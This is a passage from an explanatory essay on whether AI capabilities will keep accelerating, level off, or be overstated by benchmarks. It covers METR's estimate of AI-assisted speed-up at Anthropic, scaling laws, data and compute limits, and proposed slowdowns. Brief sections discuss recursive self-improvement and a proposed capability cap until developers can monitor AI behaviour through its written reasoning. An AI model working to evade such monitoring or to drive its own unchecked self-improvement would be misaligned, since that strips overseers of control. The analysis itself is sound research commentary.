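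METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers the company's unreleased models. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so Anthropic was making about two years of progress per year at the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the results of METR's alternative calculations, which vary a lot.

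| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

If the true figure were 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain, and the estimate of 1.4 also doesn't show how much of the change is specific to Anthropic. But all of these estimates are above 1, and a company approaching a plateau would have a figure well below 1.

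METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, AI's help alone would make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff told METR that this help came mainly from AI assisting people and less from AI working entirely by itself.

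METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop progress in the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. This is the finding most relevant to a plateau, but METR is not confident in it because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

The size of the acceleration surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

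### How far to trust the figure

The measured acceleration depends on a few recent models that independent testers cannot check. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure by adding newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October.

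Earlier in the year, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested two explanations for the Mythos jump that wouldn't imply a lasting acceleration. Mythos might have been a larger model than its predecessors, so progress would slow again once compute returned to its usual trend. Anthropic might also tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would make its own index scores higher than Epoch AI's. METR's finding about training compute weakens the first explanation but doesn't address the second.

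METR cautions that the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. METR also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But the acceleration could grow beyond METR's estimate if AI takes over more research tasks.

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's surveys for their sample size and framing,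 and warned that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains how strong such claims are if taken literally. For a fourfold gain, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought that very unlikely. A twelvefold gain on some tasks is easier to reconcile with METR's result. If AI made 45% of the research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the research as a whole would go about 1.7 times as fast.

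The amount of code is a more objective measure, though not a much better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the increase still implies that AI coding tools have more than doubled each researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. His argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which Anthropic's caveat puts in doubt.

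The most serious problem is that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply that ETV Bharat printed in full, he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

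Anthropic's earlier public statements don't fit very well with the suspicion that it exaggerated how fast its research was moving because it was about to sell shares to the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company told the public AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report put the central estimate just below 2 and said the company might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

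Outsiders can't verify the 1.9 figure from any of this. Readers who trust METR have good reason to think that progress at Anthropic on tasks with clear answers sped up, but the speedup could be modest or very large.

### More help, or just more of everything

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute the faster progress to rising inputs. A company that hires more people and buys more chips may improve its models faster even if AI makes nobody more productive.

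Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Todd points out that more revenue gives these companies more money for compute. This is also a feedback loop, but it depends on customers continuing to pay.

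METR found that training compute had not grown faster than before, but this answers only part of the objection, because a developer also needs researchers, chips for experiments and chips to run its AI agents. METR saw figures for headcount and for spending on agents, but readers of the public report can't check what those figures imply.

Some of the disagreement is about how to count AI labor. If Anthropic sets a thousand more copies of Claude to work on research, an economist can count them as additional input and METR can count them as AI speeding up research, and both would be right. Whether progress levels off depends on whether the next thousand copies cost more than the progress they bring is worth.

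### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

AI can make research twice as fast without setting off runaway improvement, which would require each generation of AI to speed up research by more than the remaining problems get harder.

Suppose one generation takes 12 months to develop. AI's help shortens the time needed for the next, but the remaining improvements are harder, which lengthens it. If the net effect is that each generation takes 80% as long as the one before, ten generations take about four and a half years, and even an unlimited number would fit into five. If each takes 120% as long, ten take 26 years, even though AI is still helping with the research.

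Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up even the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He thinks better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing. In the same month, Tom Cunningham and colleagues also found that the feedback had so far been too weak to sustain itself.

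On Naam's estimate, the present loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be self-sustaining. By a rough calculation, a gain of 100 units would then lead to another 10 to 20 through AI's help with research, those would lead to another 1 to 4, and so on, for a total of 111 to 125. AI's help would add at most about a quarter to the progress that developers would have made anyway.

METR's estimates suggest a stronger loop. By the same calculation, AI's help would make progress 1.7 times as fast if the loop's strength were about 0.4, which is at least twice Naam's figure but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop requires. This is only a sketch, because it treats the strength as fixed. The dispute is about whether the strength will grow, and METR thinks AI's contribution at Anthropic has been growing.

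Naam claimed in his September essay, published before METR's report, that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR has since found some acceleration at Anthropic, though a doubling in a year is far from runaway. Naam based much of his argument on data from OpenAI, partly because Anthropic had released less. He could be right about OpenAI and wrong about Anthropic, or both companies could be speeding up on well-defined tasks while their messier research lags. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

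Some people who expect the loop to strengthen have given dates. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI leads and concluded that Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations extend a short, steep trend into a period when AI would have to do the tasks it has so far been worst at. If even a few of those tasks still need people, they will limit the speed of everything else, as in the 100-hour job.

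AI can keep improving without a self-sustaining loop, because even a weak loop adds something as long as companies keep supplying people, chips and money. Naam expects AI to progress incredibly rapidly compared with nearly any other technology, but he disagrees with people who expect an explosion. The economics blogger Noah Smith published Naam's essay and calls himself agnostic about it. He doubts that the difference matters much in practice, because he thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" either way.

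## The case that capabilities will level off

Those who expect AI to level off mainly argue that each further improvement takes several times the resources of the last. They doubt that companies can keep multiplying their supplies of people, chips, electricity, human-written text and investors' money. They can accept that AI improved quickly in 2026 and still hold this view. A smaller group thinks language models have a limit that more resources wouldn't raise.

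### What the scaling laws imply

The evidence for diminishing returns comes from the same research that persuaded companies to build large models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that prediction error follows a power law. Each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor, the error falls by the same percentage. The same pattern holds for model size and the amount of data, and some of the trends held over more than a ten-million-fold range.

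Kaplan's team put the exponent for compute at about 0.05, which means that multiplying compute by *k* multiplies the error by *k*^−0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by only about 11%, and halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Error falls a little faster with model size and data, for which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives exponents of 0.076 and 0.095. Halving the error would take a model about 9,000 times as large or about 1,500 times as much data, as long as nothing else limited the model.

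This formula heads towards zero error, but nobody can predict text perfectly, because writers have some freedom over the next word. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a formula with a floor:

error = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 1.69 would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms are the reducible part. If the developer divides compute well between a larger model and more text, this part falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.154, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

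Ninety times the compute would halve only the reducible part of the error, while the millionfold figure is for halving the total. By Hoffmann's formula, his team's model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, has an error of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ninety times the compute would bring the total down to about 1.81, a fall of 6%. Kaplan's exponent predicts a fall of 20% for the same increase, so Hoffmann's formula predicts less improvement at this size.

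Diminishing returns alone don't produce a plateau. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible error shrinks by the same percentage every year. The table uses Hoffmann's exponent to compare compute that quadruples every year with compute that grows by a fixed amount every year, equal to what a company has today.

| Year | Reducible error left if compute quadruples yearly | Reducible error left if compute grows by a fixed amount |
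|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 81% | 90% |
| 2 | 65% | 84% |
| 5 | 34% | 76% |
| 10 | 12% | 69% |

In the right-hand column, the company removes 10% of the reducible error in the first year, but in the eleventh it removes only about 1% of what is left. It buys more compute every year and never reaches a hard limit, but by this measure its progress has nearly stopped. The question is therefore how long the inputs can keep multiplying.

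Extrapolating these formulas far beyond the data is risky. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a description of the range in which researchers fitted it, since different training set-ups can have different slopes. A better method could make the slope steeper, but the slope could also become shallower beyond the range tested.

### Error and ability

Falling error matters only if it makes models more capable. Developers usually report error as log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of this value over many tokens, and a lower average means the model predicts the text better.

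In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for its models, measured on its own code that it had kept out of their training. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, that GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step, and that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

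Converted back into probabilities, these scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the mathematician gave it 47%. These small differences separate a chatbot from a system that settles open problems. Pachocki adds that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A 6% reduction in error for ninety times the compute is therefore no basis for concluding that the model will be 6% better.

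Ability can also change a lot while the error stays the same. The table gives figures that Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December in reply to Pachocki, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
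| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

In pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict the next word. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining error doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting the next word than o1 or o3 but less capable than either.

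This weakens the argument from the scaling laws, but optimists have no law that predicts continued gains in ability. The formulas predict error quite well, and nobody has an equally good one for ability. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in error to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the error floor, though he says OpenAI doesn't know where that floor is. If he is wrong about the leaps, the next few points of error reduction could improve ability very little.

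### Running out of text

In Hoffmann's formula, a shortage of text limits a model however large it gets. If DeepMind had made Chinchilla infinitely large without giving it more text, the model-size term, about 0.08, would have fallen to zero, but the data term would have stayed at about 0.16. That data term made up two-thirds of the reducible error.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the total stock of public text written by people. It estimated that training sets would be about as large as that stock between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if companies "overtrain", which means giving a small model more text than the formulas recommend because it is cheaper to run afterwards. That period has begun, and by November 2026 the panel behind AI100, a major Stanford review, thought that developers were already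 running short of new, high-quality data.

Villalobos and his co-authors suggested that progress could continue if developers had models write training data, transferred what models learn from fields with plenty of data, or got models to learn more from each sentence. Reinforcement learning, which needs no human text to copy, has since given developers another way around the limit.

These replies are convincing for mathematics and code, where a computer can throw out bad synthetic examples, but less so for eulogies or legal strategies, which no program can reliably grade. A shortage of text might therefore leave AI improving in some fields and nearly stuck in others. But it doesn't seem to have stopped progress in pretraining yet. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026 than in any of the three years before, though OpenAI measured it only on code.

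### What reinforcement learning costs

Toby Ord, whose estimate of reinforcement learning's inefficiency came up earlier, also used OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models to work out how fast the returns to reinforcement learning diminish. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he found that a company typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking time.

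His essay version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, gives the AIME scores behind this ratio. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Across o1 and o3 together, a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

Companies could afford this because they spent almost nothing on reinforcement learning at first. If a developer starts at $10,000, a 10,000-fold increase takes the bill to $100 million, which a large company can pay. A second 10,000-fold increase takes it to $1 trillion. Ord concludes that this kind of growth will soon be impractical, and that most further gains from reasoning models will have to come from longer thinking.

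Making a model think longer takes a smaller multiple, but the company pays for it again with every answer. If an answer costs ten cents, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises the cost to $10, and a second raises it to $1,000. Some answers are worth $1,000, such as how to fix a fault that has shut down a factory, but most chatbot answers are not. If this argument is right, the best AI could keep improving for a few customers while the AI that most people use levels off.

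The best reply is that the price of a given result falls quickly. In the case Rob Wiblin described, OpenAI's cost per question fell about 400-fold in a year. At that rate, after about nine months a model could do a hundred times as much thinking for the same money. But that figure comes from one famous test on which companies were competing, so it is unlikely to be typical, and the companies would have to keep finding such savings year after year.

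Ord's ratio also describes the methods behind two models from 2024 and 2025. Developers have a strong commercial reason to replace an inefficient method instead of multiplying its budget by 10,000. Outsiders don't know whether they have done so, because no company has published comparable charts for a newer model. His argument concerns only reasoning models, so it would hold even if pretraining picked up again.

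### Chips, power and money

The most advanced models take less compute to train than many people assumed. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models the company released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and often far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training. A training run of 10^26 calculations would take about 29,000 of these chips 100 days. At around 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts. By Hoffmann's formula, halving the reducible error would take 90 times as much computation. Doing that in the same 100 days would require 2.6 million chips and 3.6 gigawatts, the output of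 three or four large nuclear reactors. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but halving the error again would take another 90 times as much computation.

So there appears to be room for one more large step, but barely for two. The counterargument is that developers are getting more out of each calculation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks greater efficiency, more than total compute, explains a very large part of the recent acceleration. METR also tentatively found that Anthropic faces no significant bottleneck within a year, which is consistent with this view.

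Politics may limit the power available to AI data centres sooner than engineering does. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections. Companies can build elsewhere, including abroad, but each refusal causes delay, which matters when they plan to multiply compute every year.

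Funding for AI depends on investors' confidence. The AI100 panel wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its effects don't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, while Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the gains on the US stock market in 2025. When the newsletter Newcomer polled the audience at a summit of founders and investors in November 2026, 80% thought the industry was in a bubble, though most were optimistic about Anthropic's coming sale of shares. Later that month the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*.

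A crash would move AI developers from the left-hand column of the earlier table towards the right-hand one, but it would not make existing models worse, and the slowdown would take years to become obvious. Companies whose revenue is growing as fast as Benjamin Todd reported could also pay for much of the growth themselves.

But revenue can't keep multiplying for long either. A company that earned $50 billion and quadrupled its revenue every year would overtake the entire US economy, at about $30 trillion, in the fifth year. Growth in AI spending therefore has to slow eventually to roughly the growth rate of the economy, unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster. This is probably the best argument for a levelling off, because it doesn't depend on any particular method. However, it suggests a levelling off in the early 2030s and is of little use for predicting what will happen in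 2027.

### Whether the method has a ceiling

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks more resources would not be enough. In talks in 2023 he argued that a language model's errors pile up. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of being right is 37% for a 100-token answer and about 1 in 23,000 for a 1,000-token answer.

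The arithmetic in LeCun's formula is correct, but its assumptions don't hold for today's models. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and agents run their code and read the error message. If models could not recover, tasks that take a person a working week would be practically impossible for them. The formula still explains why reliability is so valuable, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish at the same success rate.

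LeCun also argues that text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and handling things, so a system trained mainly on text won't understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. The results above don't rebut this, because METR's tasks and nearly every benchmark in the ECI take place on a computer. A model could keep improving on all of them and still be unable to clear a table. LeCun thinks this method will reach a limit, but he expects other kinds of AI to get past it.

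The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks handle familiar cases well but go wrong on cases unlike their training data. He proposes combining them with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, as a calculator does. Developers have partly done this by letting models run code and use programs that check proofs, and Marcus deserves some credit for that. But if language models keep improving with these tools, the limits of models without them matter little in practice.

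New mathematics is hard to reconcile with a simple version of his argument. Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Claude cannot have copied that proof from its training data. Still, models may go beyond their training data only where a computer can check whether they have succeeded.

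Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who formerly led Cohere's research lab, makes a narrower claim in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that size has become a poor guide to ability because smaller, better-trained models keep overtaking larger ones. GPT-4.5 and o3 are a good example, as are Anthropic's frontier models, with their modest training runs. Her argument undermines the case for building ever-larger models, but it doesn't imply that models will stop getting better. If small models keep overtaking large ones, developers need less compute for the next advance.

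Hooker was one of 12 experts on the panel of AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which publishes a report every five years. The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, was led by the Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge and came out on 10 November 2026. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that scaling is now running into limits on data and compute. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

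*AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the panel's finding that the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five if the current pace continues. Headlines nevertheless made the panel's report sound like a forecast of a plateau. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Another annual review from the same Stanford institute, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), lists among its main findings that AI capability is not plateauing. The two reports can both be right if one method is yielding less and others are taking over.

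### Earlier announcements of a wall

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus pointed out that the scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, like the trend in computer chips, and that models remained unreliable. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March. His complaint about reliability remained fair for years, but the systems he was writing about were far from leveling off.

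The reports of November 2024 had better evidence. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped start the push for larger models at OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that there was no wall.

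OpenAI's new figures suggest that the reporters were right about pretraining. Orion became GPT-4.5, which was a better predictor than o1 but less capable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. But AI kept improving. Within weeks of the reports, that December, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 22 points more than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index with almost the same pretraining error.

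GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, after OpenAI had spent years raising expectations. Several critics, including Marcus, took the result as confirmation that scaling had failed. People who already used o3 had some reason to be unimpressed, since GPT-5 scored 150 on Anthropic's version of the ECI and o3 scored 149. But people who had been using GPT-4o got a model that scored more than 20 points higher. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was another 24 points ahead of GPT-5.

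In the last two cases, the critics had correctly identified a failing method or a small improvement from one model to the next, but they were wrong to generalize from it to AI as a whole. Three announcements are too few to show how often such warnings fail, and people cite these three because they failed.

Progress in pretraining then picked up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

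People who expect a levelling off can explain the acceleration as a single catch-up. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model at the turning point as two years of research arriving at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply that research and use the chips it had accumulated. If so, progress should slow when the backlog runs out. OpenAI gives a fairly similar explanation, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

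The blogger nostalgebraist applies the same reasoning to ability in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of progress on the ECI in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Because each company sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration might come from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI, rather than from AI's help with research. That would make it a one-off step too, although progress would continue at the faster rate until something else slowed it.

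The figures may also be misleading. Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that but concedes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which would affect comparisons with GPT-4. Anthropic's curve is some evidence against a pure measurement error, since 机器之心 reports that the company's unreleased November model also reached a much lower pretraining error, along with a clearly higher ability score than Fable 5.2. The curves are too short to show whether the catch-up has ended.

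### Slowing down by choice

AI could also stop improving because people decide to stop it. Amodei published a second essay about slowing the frontier on 30 November 2026, and Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* lists what Anthropic had done. The company delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

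A single delay barely changes a long trend. At 14 ECI points a year, a six-week delay sets progress back by less than two points, and progress then continues at its previous rate. Delays that recur with every generation lower the rate itself. If a new generation normally takes four months, 14 extra days each time would slow progress by about 10%, and 90 extra days by about 43%. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

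Pachocki's proposal would go further. He wants developers to agree on a level of log-perplexity that none will pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Frontier models would stop improving on that measure for as long as the limit held.

Ability might keep rising under a limit on pretraining. Kaplan warns that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and that it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. This has in effect already happened at OpenAI, whose pretraining error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while its models improved enormously. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, outside auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop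 the next.

A voluntary slowdown is also more fragile than a technical ceiling, because any company can end its own pause and gain a lead over those still waiting. Tech Trenches recounts that Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence while trying to set an example, and that its racing encourages others to race.

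Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company has delayed a training run out of caution or because of technical trouble. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its run, as Tech Trenches complains, and nobody outside will see the run begin. A company in technical trouble could describe its delay as caution. Caution could also make a company look stuck, because its released models would not improve while it kept better ones internal. Anthropic had three such internal models by December.

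## The case that test gains overstate practical ability

Most arguments that AI will keep improving or level off treat test scores as a fair measure of what AI can do. People who hold the third position accept that scores are rising but think the amount of ordinary work people can rely on AI to do is rising much more slowly. Their best evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, which have published how often AI agents succeed at tasks the companies' own staff wanted done.

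### Why tests suit AI

A test needs tasks that every model can attempt under the same conditions and that somebody can score. Much ordinary work doesn't meet those requirements. In *Against the METR graph*, a January 2026 critique, Nathan Witkin discusses five differences that METR itself had identified between its time-horizon tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, a computer scores the result, the AI doesn't have to deal with anyone else, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt, and nothing changes unless the AI changes it.

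Booking a venue for a conference differs in all five ways. The organiser has to negotiate with a hotel and stay within a budget, another customer may take the date in the meantime, and a deposit paid to the wrong hotel may be impossible to recover. No program can check afterwards whether the venue was a good choice.

METR also scored its tasks for 16 kinds of messiness. Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks METR should have made this its main result. The models in that comparison are long out of date, so the 30% figure is too. He also identified 35 of METR's task groups. Of these, eleven had published solutions, which models may have seen in training, and another ten had public tasks. METR has since added new tasks, so these proportions have probably changed.

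The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals can change along the way, and that people may not agree at the end whether the work was good. Long tests are also expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

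Drawing test tasks from real jobs helps only partly. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers 44 occupations and took the work of hundreds of experts. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) uses it as an example of why benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. OpenAI concedes that GDPval misses some of the nuance of real work, according to Aventine's *Is AI Getting Better or Not?* (2025).

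Aventine also cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, even though models were setting records on coding benchmarks at the time. The tools of late 2026 are much better, so the result can't be used to judge them, but it shows that high scores on coding tests don't guarantee faster coding.

### Skills that developers add one at a time

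Developers also train models on the kinds of task that tests contain. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, describes a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement learning environments where models practice using a web browser or writing a financial model in Excel. Patel takes this as a sign that models can't learn on the job. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, and developers would have little reason to pay for this practice if they expected models to pick up such skills by themselves soon.

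Patel accepts that it's more efficient to teach a skill such as using a browser once, for every copy of the model, than to have each copy learn it separately. But he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist who had to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, though, and it wouldn't be worth building a training programme for this laboratory's slides and then another for the biologist's next small task.

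A commenter on the essay thought AI could get around this by brute force. Tens of thousands of copies could gather experience at work, and the developer could use that experience to train them all. AI might then learn a new job sooner than a person, even if it needed 1,000 times as much data. The commenter conceded that this approach wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. It would probably work well for jobs that thousands of people do in much the same way, but badly for the biologist's slides.

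Patel concludes that models get more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. He doesn't expect a plateau. He thinks AI that learns as people do will arrive within a decade or two and that most people underestimate how much it will change the world.

His argument looks weaker in one respect than it did in December 2025. He found it very implausible that models without a child's ability to learn could automate AI research. They haven't automated it, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest they can already speed it up considerably.

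### What OpenAI and Google recorded

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded in its researchers' sessions. When it first published the results in September, it counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. That probably overstates the agents' success rate, since they do best on tasks with a clear outcome. The successes also included tasks where people had stepped in, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

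The November update changed the method and counts tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% in March to 35% in October on tasks of four to eight hours.

Those averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The figures in the table come from TechRadar and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, except for one from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

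| Kind of work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

All of this work happens on a computer, at a company whose staff know how to use AI. An agent that can monitor a training run well may still fail three times out of four at writing the software that serves the finished model to customers.

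### Naam's comparison

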